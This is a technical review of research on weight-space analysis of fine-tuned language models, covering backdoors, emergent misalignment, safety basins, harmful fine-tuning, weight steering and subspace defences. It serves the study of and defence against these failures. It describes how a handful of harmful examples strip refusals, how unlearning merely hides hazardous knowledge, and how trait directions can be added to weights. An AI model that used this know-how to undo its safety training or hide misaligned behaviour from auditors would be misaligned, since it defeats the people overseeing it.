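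In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each feedforward neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models were deliberately trained to have backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention it. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and the concepts their outputs add.

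They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. This fits with how much hazardous knowledge Zhong and Raghunathan recovered from Zephyr-RMU.

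Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single one often responds to unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), argues for also looking at a neuron's output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's activations. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

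Reading individual neurons may get harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An auditor of a large fine-tune therefore needs a way to choose which neurons to read. Ranking them by how much their weights changed has the same flaw as ranking directions by variance, since a large change in a neuron that is almost never active has little effect. It is more useful to rank neurons by the change in their output vector multiplied by their activation on the prompts of interest.

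## Perturbing weights along random directions

PCA and the singular value decomposition take their directions from the weight updates. Random directions don't depend on any data, so they seem like a neutral choice. Some researchers project a set of models onto random directions to map them, while others move a single model along random directions and plot how its behaviour changes.

### Drawing a map

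Suppose the weights of two models differ by a vector of length D. The inner product of this vector with a direction whose entries are independent standard normal numbers is normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance D². The average of the squared inner products over k independent random directions therefore estimates D², with a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of √(2/k).

On a two-dimensional map, that spread is 100%. The squared distance on the map is the true squared distance times an exponential random variable with mean 1. The chance that this factor falls below x is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is 10% at x = 0.105. About one pair of models in ten therefore appears at less than a third of its true distance. Eight unrelated models, which are all about equally far apart, form 28 pairs, so a random map will show about three of those pairs as close neighbours.

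More dimensions solve the problem. The spread is 10% with 200 dimensions and 1% with 20,000. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which dates from 1984, covers all pairs at once. For n points, some linear projection to k dimensions keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε, as long as k is at least

4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

and drawing projections at random will find one. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Twenty models with a tolerance of 10% need about 2,600 dimensions, whether they have a million weights or a trillion. The lemma promises nothing useful about two.

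Random projection is therefore a good way to shrink the data before PCA. The 30,000 random dimensions that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used for ResNet's weights distort a squared distance by only about 0.8%. Small cosines are more accurate when computed from the exact Gram matrix, because projecting to k dimensions adds an error of about 1/√k to a cosine near zero, however small the cosine is. With 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.016, more than twice the average cosine between the 150 adapters in *Mostly Reading*.

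### Setting the scale of a surface

How flat a surface looks depends on how long the two plotted directions are relative to the network's weights, and those weights can change size without changing what the network computes.

A neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged might have one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 leaves the output the same. But adding 0.1 to each weight raises the output by 21% in the original version (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21) and by 102% in the rescaled one (10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02). A plot of the loss would show a much steeper valley around the rescaled version, even though both versions compute the same function.

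Li and colleagues saw this in an image classifier that they trained once with small batches and once with large ones. When they plotted the loss between the two solutions, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a sharp one. When they added weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, the valleys swapped shapes. The small-batch classifier did better on new images both times, so the shapes mostly reflected the size of the weights.

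Their remedy, filter normalisation, rescales each piece of the random direction to match the weights it will change:

d ← (d/‖d‖)·‖θ‖.

Here d and θ are the parts of the direction and of the model that belong to one filter. In a fully connected layer, a filter is the row of weights that feeds one neuron. In the example above, both versions of the neuron would now be changed in proportion to their weights, so a 10% increase in the weights would raise the output of each by 21% (11 × 0.11 = 1.21). With this correction, flatter valleys were associated with lower test error. Normalising whole layers instead of single filters worked less well, and in one case the classifier with the flatter valley generalised worse.

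Plots for language models don't all follow this practice. Peng and colleagues normalise by layer, so a step of 0.5 adds noise with half the norm of each layer's weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* adds noise of the same scale to every weight. It reports that the flat region of Qwen2.5-32B is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model, but some of that difference could arise because the two models' weights differ in typical size.

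### A random direction gives the average curvature

Even with the right scale, a random surface leaves out most of what matters for fine-tuning. Let H be the Hessian of the loss, and u a random direction of length 1 in a model with n weights. No direction is special, so the average of uuᵀ over all such directions must be a multiple of the identity matrix, and since its trace is 1, that multiple is 1/n. The average curvature along u is then

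E[uᵀHu] = tr(H)/n.

The trace of H is the sum of its curvatures, so dividing it by n gives their average. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a curvature of 1 along 100 directions and 0 along the rest. The curvature along a random direction is then 100/10⁹, or 10⁻⁷, on average, compared with 1 for a fine-tune that moves along one of the sharp directions. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so a random move has to be about 3,200 times as long to do the same damage.

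Repeating the plot with new random directions doesn't help reveal sharp ones. In this example, the curvature along a random direction varies by only about √(2/100), or 14%, so every surface would look about equally flat. We should expect similar plots from different random directions whether or not the model has sharp directions.

Li and colleagues warned about a related problem, that a surface can look convex just because positive curvatures outweigh negative ones on average. To check for this, they computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at each point of their plots. For one network, the negative curvatures stayed below 1% of the size of the positive ones. The calculation needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, so it doesn't require storing the full matrix. It could also find sharp directions around a language model.

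### The safety basin

Surfaces of this kind for the safety of language models began with the "safety basin" that Peng and colleagues found around four chat models, one each from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. Their VISAGE score puts a number on the basin's average depth:

VISAGE = E[100 − S(α)], for α between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < 100.

S(α) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse after a step of α. The team averaged the score over three random directions because three gave nearly the same result as eight.

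The condition S(α) < 100 leaves out every point where all the attacks succeed. A model that refuses everything up to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it gets a perfect 100, as does one that keeps refusing up to 0.4. The score is therefore a poor measure of the basin's width, which would show how far a model can move. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring width separately.

They fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples to see whether the score predicts the damage. These are the percentages of 520 harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse:

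| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher score remained slightly safer, but the gap is at most four points, and with only two models the order would be right half the time by chance. (Another table in the paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4.) Ten examples were enough to break the safety of both models despite their basins, which is the more striking result.

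Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to harmful fine-tuning dragging a model out of its basin. When they mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the fine-tuned model stayed safe and remained on the flat floor of their surface. But that surface runs through the fine-tuned models, and its height is the failure rate, so "outside the basin" only means that the model no longer refuses. The basin could explain the damage only if its edge were known before fine-tuning, and the edge found with random directions is in the wrong place by a factor of thousands.

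The VISAGE score also depends on the prompt and the method of detecting refusals. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, cut an earlier Mistral model's score from 74 to 21 without any change to its weights. The team searched for refusal phrases, so meaningless text counted as a successful attack, and LLaMA2 produced meaningless text at steps of ±0.5. This doesn't explain the whole edge of the basin, since at −0.25 the model was still fluent and began a guide to creating computer viruses. Scoring with a safety classifier, LLaMAGuard 2, also gave a basin shape. At +0.25, LLaMA2 still refused the virus request but could no longer answer a simple sum, so a flat safety score doesn't mean the model's other abilities are intact.

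### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* compares random directions with the worst-case direction, the one that raises the loss most for a given step length, which the researchers found using gradient ascent. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, maths, coding and safety. All three models showed basins along random directions. Along the worst-case direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step plotted.

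Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The researchers took the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and each fine-tuned version, rescaled it to the same length as the random directions, and plotted the scores along it. The direction to the official long-context version of Qwen gave a basin much like the random one. One pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower and steeper basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples, while the other scores held up.

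The paper also lists how far each change moves the weights:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful examples from AdvBench | 0.071 |

The paper concludes from these lengths that all the fine-tunes lie inside the basin. They do in terms of distance, but this is misleading about safety because random noise doesn't test moves as large as theirs along a single direction. Noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of 251 over 7 billion weights, but it moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction. The harmful fine-tune moves the model 0.071 along its own direction, about 24 times as far as the noise does, and the longer Alpaca fine-tune moves it about 1,000 times as far as the noise.

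A statistical test in the paper has the same limit. Based on 100,000 samples, the paper concludes with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score exactly unchanged at the chosen noise level. Thousands of harmful directions could exist without affecting that percentage, because a random direction would almost never be close to any of them.

The paper does prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight before answering. Let S̄(θ) be the smoothed model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any update Δθ,

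S̄(θ + Δθ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The proof assumes nothing about the network except that its score is bounded. It works because the noise clouds around the old and new weights overlap, and the overlap depends only on how far apart their centres are compared with σ.

A guarantee this general holds only within a very small radius. With a smoothed score of 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038 from the original weights. At 0.01, which the paper lists as its guaranteed region, the formula guarantees a score of only 0.02. At 0.071, the distance of the harmful fine-tune, it guarantees practically nothing. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a model run without the added noise, which is how people normally run models.

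For ordinary fine-tuning, the paper instead proposes an empirical rule that a benign fine-tune should do less harm than random noise, because its purpose is to improve the model. The researchers tested this on small GPT-2 models with 127 million weights. Adding noise to the weights throughout pretraining made a model more robust to noise and reduced forgetting during later fine-tuning. They describe the correspondence between the two as strict, but their own figures include a counterexample. A model trained with mild dropout, which randomly disturbs activations, handled noise better than the standard model but forgot more during fine-tuning. At the highest noise level, its loss was 4.97, against 7.41 for the standard model. After the maths fine-tuning that moved the weights furthest, its loss on the original text was 11.79, against 7.64 for the standard model.

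The most useful plot for emergent misalignment, in an appendix, follows Qwen2.5-7B along two gradients, one from the insecure code of Betley and colleagues and one from the secure version. General knowledge held up about equally well along both, but refusals failed much sooner along the insecure gradient. The two directions are a matched pair, so the difference isn't just an effect of training on code. The paper overstates this result by calling it an explanation of emergent misalignment. Refusing harmful requests is a different behaviour from giving malicious answers to harmless questions, and moving along an initial gradient is not the same as fine-tuning.

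### A basin that is narrow in some directions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, also measured how far a model can move before it becomes unsafe. Their alignment direction is the difference between a chat model and its unaligned base model, and their harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful data. They report these tolerances, in relative units:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
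|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins along random directions. The harmful direction is also nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, and Yang and colleagues conclude that orthogonal moves are what endanger safety, a result they describe as a "narrow safety basin". Since random directions are nearly orthogonal too, the danger must come from something more specific about the harmful direction.

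The cosines in *AsFT* don't support its inference that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to the alignment direction. *AsFT* reports an average cosine of 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions, and 0.0085 for random directions. But for two random vectors with 7 billion entries, the expected absolute value is only about 0.00001, so the random figure is hundreds of times too large for a comparison of whole models. The harmful direction overlaps with the alignment direction more than chance would predict.

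Yang and colleagues turned their idea into a defence that penalises the part of an update orthogonal to the alignment direction. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on news classification with 10% harmful data mixed in, the defence reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, with the same accuracy on the task. Lisa, an earlier defence that limits how far the weights drift, only reduced it to 16.8%. This is decent evidence that the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance, even if orthogonality is a poor description of the dangerous directions.

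### Why an orthogonal start may not last

Springer and colleagues argue that even if only a few directions are dangerous, a fine-tune that starts at right angles to them can later move along them, because the gradient changes as the weights do.

A loss with two weights is enough to see how. Let v be a safety-critical weight and u a harmless one, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −u − cuv.

Training starts at u = v = 0, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only u. Gradient descent then increases u at the rate 1 + cv and v at the rate cu. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about ct²/2. If moving v reduces safety by ½λv², the reduction is about λc²t⁴/8. It is almost zero at first, but doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

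For a full model, with g as the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, the path begins as

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²(∇g)g.

The first term can be orthogonal to every sensitive direction while the second is not. Springer and colleagues prove that safety falls at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training if the curvature of the safety skill is concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient is nearly orthogonal to them, and the term (∇g)g has a component along them of at least a certain size. The proof also assumes smooth functions and gradient flow, which is idealised training with infinitely small steps and no noise from batches.

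Springer and colleagues call the resulting damage inevitable, but their third condition already assumes the push towards the sensitive directions. In the example, v stays at 0 if c is 0. Measuring whether real fine-tuning has such a push, and how strong it is, took too much compute for them to do. They prove only that starting at right angles to the sensitive directions doesn't guarantee safety.

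Their experiments test the other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a judge rate the harmfulness of answers to 520 prompts from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning, LLaMA's harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 with school maths, 3.82 with risky financial advice and 4.51 with openly harmful data. With LoRA, the maths and dialogue-summary fine-tunes both scored 1.10, so neither caused measurable damage.

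They then calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for a set of safe answers. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for most of the harmful datasets than for the benign ones, but after LoRA fine-tuning it didn't track harmfulness.

To make the calculation feasible, they projected both the update and the gradients behind F onto 4,096 random dimensions per matrix, which reintroduces the error in small inner products. Squaring those errors adds about ‖Δθ‖²·tr(F)/4,096 to the expected score, even for an update with no true overlap. In a matrix with 4.2 million entries, that is about 1,000 times the true score of a random update. The score could therefore rank datasets partly by how far training on them moved the weights. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update, or scoring a random update of the same length, would show how much of the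 pattern remains.

### Choosing directions for the question

Random directions are the right choice when the disturbance has no preferred direction, which is roughly true of rounding weights to a less precise format and of adding noise as a defence. In these cases, a plot over a few normalised random directions is reliable if it includes scores for both general ability and safety. It should also show a continuous measure, such as a log-probability margin. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* found that likelihood-based scores change smoothly where pass-or-fail scores stay flat, and that a model disturbed within the basin often rewords its refusals.

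To study fine-tuning, the plot should include the weight updates from a harmful fine-tune and its matched control. Both directions should use the same scale, with marks on the axis showing where each fine-tune stopped, because extending a short update past that point can cause damage that the training itself did not. A direction found by gradient ascent can serve as a worst case.

Gradients on harmful and harmless text also provide directions, without requiring a finished fine-tune. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) used such gradients to draw surfaces for Llama-3 8B before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The curvature pattern changed by only 1.46% for harmful text, compared with 20.37% for general text, and they infer that the model's safety mechanisms survived. But their measure of change is one minus the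 absolute value of a correlation, so it would also be zero if all the curvatures had grown tenfold or switched sign. Checking their inference also requires the heights of the two surfaces and the model's actual refusals.

The gradient can change direction during training, so directions computed from the starting model may miss the ones that matter later. Researchers could test for the drift that Springer and colleagues predict, without the computationally demanding second-order calculation, by recomputing the harmful gradient at several checkpoints and measuring its cosine similarity with the next segment of the training path. Repeating these measurements on a matched control would show whether the drift is specific to harmful data.

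## Testing whether a weight direction carries a behaviour

Misaligned models may lie further along some weight direction than aligned ones for reasons unrelated to misalignment, such as the length of the answers they were trained on. Researchers can test whether the direction contributes to misaligned behaviour by adding it to a model that behaves well, removing it from one that behaves badly, and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

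### Running the test

The direction w, which is the average harmful update minus the average control update, has to come from different runs than the ones that test it. If each of six seeds is used to train a harmful fine-tune and a matched control, four seeds can supply w and the other two can test it. Computing w from all six would include weight changes specific to the test models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes suitable controls for testing whether a weight direction carries a behaviour. For 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, it pairs the harmful fine-tune with a second one trained on the same prompts with aligned answers, using the same settings and seed. It uses only one seed per dataset, so a direction from one pair would still need testing on others.

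To add w, one runs the original model with the weights θ + αw for several values of α. To remove it from a test fine-tune, one subtracts the part of the update that lies along w:

Δθ′ = Δθ − (Δθ·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. An update with a cosine of 0.2 to w loses only 4% of its squared length this way. Removal can therefore fail even if w matters, because the rest of the update may produce the same behaviour. If adding w makes a model misaligned but removing it cures nothing, w is probably one of several routes to misalignment.

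Both interventions need controls of the same rank and length. Projecting a random direction out of an update with billions of entries removes almost nothing, so the control for removal should subtract a random vector as long as the update's component along w. This control is still weak, because models withstand random weight changes much larger than the harmful fine-tunes that break them. A stricter control uses a direction produced by training, such as the difference between two harmless fine-tunes on different topics, rescaled to the length of w.

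For directions in activations, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) requires the real direction to have more than twice the effect of every control. The controls are a random direction, one at right angles to the real direction, and one from the wrong layer or source. The wrong-source control is the most informative, because a random direction is already almost at right angles to the real one, which makes the first two controls nearly the same test.

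The test has to measure coherence and general ability as well as the target behaviour. When Nadaf added a "persona" direction to a model's activations, misaligned answers reached 45.4% at a strength of 0.3 and fell to 5.4% at 0.5. At 0.5, only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned, so the drop did not show that the model had recovered. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that equally long moves in weight space can have very different effects on general ability, so ability has to be tested directly rather than inferred from the length of the move.

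### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering is a simple way to build a direction for a chosen trait. A system prompt asks a model to show the trait, for example sycophancy, while it answers a set of simple questions. Another prompt asks for the opposite. Researchers then train one LoRA fine-tune on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts, and subtract:

w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

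Both fine-tunes start from the same weights, so w is also the difference between their updates, and whatever the updates have in common cancels. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the style of the training answers and the second for flattery. If the sycophantic update is (5, 1) and the update for the opposite behaviour is (5, −1), their difference is (0, 2), which contains only flattery. The sycophantic update alone has a cosine of 0.2 with the flattery direction, so adding it would mostly change the style.

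Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model runs. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, weight steering worked better than activation steering, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. In another test, a model trained never to refuse school maths questions was asked harmful questions written as maths problems. A weight direction learned from blatantly harmful requests restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not.

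Mixing refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly well, so it isn't clear that weight steering improves on this simpler remedy. The developers tried only one form of activation steering. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which don't show how much the added direction reduces general ability.

They also used the method for monitoring, by computing the cosine between an "evil" weight direction and the updates from other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the cosine distinguished training on emergent-misalignment datasets from training on control datasets, without needing a prompt on which the model misbehaved. The result is more convincing because one version of the direction came from personality questions instead of the emergent-misalignment datasets.

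This result is some of the better evidence that weights can reveal harmful training, though it predicts which kind of dataset a model learned from, not how badly the model behaves. Differences in LoRA seeds could also lower the cosines. Nadaf's gradient measure ranked unrelated datasets poorly, but that doesn't contradict this result, because the measure used a gradient at the starting model and the "evil" direction comes from finished fine-tunes.

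### Shared directions among misaligned models

If one direction can steer several models, their harmful updates may have something in common. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports that weight updates from fine-tuning on different narrow harmful datasets have relatively high cosine similarities and overlapping subspaces. The paper concludes that these datasets lead training to the same set of weight directions.

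One of its measures is the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Small angles mean little without a baseline, since two planes in three dimensions always share a line, which makes their first angle zero. In the thousands of dimensions of a weight matrix, small random subspaces have angles close to 90°, so smaller angles show some shared structure.

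The paper also mixed pairs of misaligned models by interpolating between their weights:

θ₀ + tΔθ₁ + (1 − t)Δθ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

The mixtures stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. This shows that no barrier separates the two models, but the same result could occur without a shared direction. Suppose the updates are at right angles, and each raises a misalignment score by 5 through its own set of weights. If the score responds roughly linearly, each update contributes about 2.5 at the midpoint, so the mixture also scores about 5.

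The cosines are better evidence of shared directions, but linking those directions to harm requires a comparison with harmless fine-tunes. Kaushik and colleagues argue that adapters for unrelated tasks may share directions too, and datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice also have a common format. If the shared directions are linked to harm, the average cosine between harmful updates should exceed the average cosine between harmful updates and updates from good advice in the same format.

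In an experiment by Nadaf, this comparison removed most of an apparent effect. Nadaf trained one model on harmful data from four domains and another on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. The harmful mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (natural-log units) and the harmless one raised it by 115.2, so about 90% of the increase did not depend on the data being harmful. A judge separated the models much more clearly, rating 26.9% of the first model's answers as misaligned and 1.0% of the second's.

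Nadaf also added the updates from four harmful fine-tunes, without further training. The sum raised the log-probability by 115.6 nats, but three of the four updates each raised it more on their own. Either the updates interfere with one another or the measure had already levelled off. Either way, adding more updates that share a direction does not simply produce more misalignment.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

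Several defences are based on the assumption that safety occupies identifiable directions, which a fine-tune can avoid damaging. SafeLoRA, for example, uses the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version as a "safety subspace". *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA projects a fine-tune's update onto this subspace if the projected and original updates are too dissimilar.

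Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions of the difference in every matrix. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on 20,000 maths problems, 4,000 harmful examples, or a mixture with 20% harmful data.

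Next, they kept only the part of each fine-tuning update along the strongest alignment directions, and measured accuracy on school maths problems and harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. One control used randomly chosen directions from the same difference, and another used directions from a random matrix.

A quarter of the directions from any set kept about a quarter of the update's squared length, but the alignment directions affected behaviour more. For the harmful fine-tune of the smallest Qwen model, they raised harmfulness from 1.55 to 1.80, while the two controls raised it to 1.66 and 1.65. The alignment directions also preserved more of the improvement from maths training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions carry learning in general and amplify helpful and harmful changes equally.

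Their results for the mixed dataset are less even than "equally" suggests. The table gives the share of the full fine-tune's effect that remained when they kept half the directions.

| Qwen-2.5 model | Maths gain, alignment directions | Maths gain, random matrix | Added harm, alignment directions | Added harm, random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| 3B | 33% | 25% | 42% | 19% |
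| 7B | 14% | 14% | 45% | 27% |

In the 7B model, the alignment directions preserved much more of the added harm than random ones did, but no more of the maths gain. This could indicate some selectivity. But with a quarter of the directions, the 1.5B model showed the reverse. The 7B model's full maths gain was only seven percentage points, and the results don't include the spread over seeds, so they support neither perfect equality nor a usable safety subspace.

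Ponkshe and colleagues also describe removing the alignment directions from the mixed update, and report that utility and harmfulness fell together. But their table can't show the effect of removal. Its scores rise with the number of directions, as they would if the directions had been kept, and the caption also describes the directions as kept.

They then measured how much the strongest subspaces of different updates overlap. The maths and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than with the alignment update, which they take as evidence against a safety subspace. But the maths and harmful fine-tunes had the same starting model and similar training, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer post-training. The two short fine-tunes might overlap more for that reason alone. They also reversed the sign of the alignment update to represent a loss of alignment, but this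 doesn't change the result because this kind of overlap ignores sign.

The difference between a base model and its chat version is a poor safety direction because it also includes everything else the model learned in post-training, such as following instructions and formatting answers. A contrastive pair can cancel more of these other changes, which may be why weight steering could restore refusals even if the largest alignment directions aren't specific to safety.

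*Safety at One Shot* (2026) seems to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues. It reports that a correction along 20 directions restored a harmfully fine-tuned model's safety without reducing its usefulness. By contrast, 1% of the alignment directions (about 15 in the larger matrices of the 1.5B Qwen model) accounted for almost none of the harm in the mixed fine-tune.

Both results can be true, because a correction doesn't have to reverse the weight change that caused the damage. If an update lowers a safety score by 5, a short move along any direction that raises the score by 5 offsets it. *Safety at One Shot* shows that a few directions are enough for a repair, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked for harmful changes along a different set of directions. The two papers do disagree about how much utility a model loses when it is made safer. Ponkshe and colleagues expect a proportional loss.

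Pruning also provides evidence that safety depends on a small part of the weights. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 3% of the weights, chosen for their role in safety, made safety collapse. They say that removing a similar share elsewhere left the model's capabilities intact. For the claim that safety has a separate subspace, it matters more whether those capabilities also survive removal of the safety-critical 3%.

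*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) starts from the premise that safety is entangled with general learning. It reparameterizes the weights to make safety-critical and task-specific components easier to keep apart during fine-tuning, rather than looking for an existing separation.

### Why a narrow change spreads

Some entanglement follows from how gradient descent works. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must also change a model's outputs on other inputs, an effect they call spillover. A model with two weights is enough to see why.

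Suppose a model's output for an input (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with a target output of 1. Changing θ₂ would not affect the output for this input, so gradient descent changes only θ₁ and ends at θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0. This also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) from 0 to 0.6, although that input was not in the training data. The output for (0, 1) is still 0.

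The weights (1, −0.75) would also have fitted the training example, and would have left the other output at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Gradient descent does not find these weights because the training data contains no information about the other input. Penalising long updates would not help, because these weights are further from the starting weights, at a distance of 1.25 instead of 1. Adding the other input to the training data, with its old output as the target, would help gradient descent find them. This may be why mixing safe examples into harmful data kept a model safe in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

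In a larger model, the gradients of the training outputs span a set of directions called the tangent space. Moving the weights along one of these directions may also change the outputs for other prompts. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the typical size of that change per unit moved, along whichever direction in the space affects the other prompts least. Awasthi and colleagues show that the average squared change on the other prompts is at least a constant times

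(γ‖r₀‖/σ)².

Here r₀ lists the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and σ is the most that the training outputs can change per unit moved. In the example, γ is 0.6 and the other two quantities are 1, so the expression equals 0.36, the square of the unwanted change.

The bound depends on the least responsive direction, so it weakens as the training set grows. The proof also requires far fewer training outputs than weights. In a typical emergent-misalignment experiment, 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each, with a score for each of 150,000 possible tokens, would make 90 billion outputs, while the Qwen model has only 14 billion weights. The theorem also assumes squared error and updates so small that the model responds almost linearly, so it does not apply directly to these experiments.

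Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models and small networks with 80-dimensional inputs. Spillover rose with the overlap, and a penalty on movement shortened the updates but didn't prevent spillover. Spillover was also greater on inputs further from the training examples, which they take as evidence that closeness doesn't explain it. But they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, and in a linear model a larger input produces a larger change anyway.

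Spillover includes every change in output, good or bad. The theory helps explain why training on code can affect answers about other subjects, and it fits the finding that maths updates and harmful updates have overlapping directions. But it doesn't explain why the answers become malicious.

### Blocking a subspace in activations and in weights

Nadaf blocked a suspected misalignment subspace while the model was training. To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with their writer described as reckless and harmful and once with the writer described as cautious and helpful. The differences in activations gave up to four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space at each of three layers. Nadaf saved these directions before training the models used to test them.

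During training on risky financial advice, every forward pass replaced the activation h at those layers with

h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the saved directions. This deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace. Nadaf switched the deletion off before testing the model, so the test measured what the weights had learned.

For the comparison in weight space, Nadaf trained only the two types of matrix that write into the model's running activations. A filter deleted the part of each gradient that would have made these matrices write along the saved directions. Another run kept only that part. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that showed the narrow behaviour the dataset taught, which was reckless advice in the dataset's own domain.

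| Intervention during training | Broadly misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Subspace deleted from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace deleted from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None, only two matrix types trained | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Subspace deleted from weight gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the subspace kept in weight gradients | 11.5% | 50.7% |

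Deleting the subspace from activations prevented broad misalignment completely, but deleting it from the weight gradients had no effect. This is likely because training can still change activations in the subspace indirectly. Let p be the activation along a persona direction in the subspace, and q the activation along a direction outside it. If a later, frozen part of the model adds q to p, training can raise p by raising q. Deleting the subspace from the gradients doesn't prevent this, but deleting it from the activations does, because that removes p regardless of how it was produced.

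The run that kept only the subspace supports this explanation. Weight updates along those directions alone produced 11.5% misaligned answers, so the directions can carry some of the behaviour, but training can also produce it without them. The filter's failure by itself might wrongly suggest that the directions are irrelevant.

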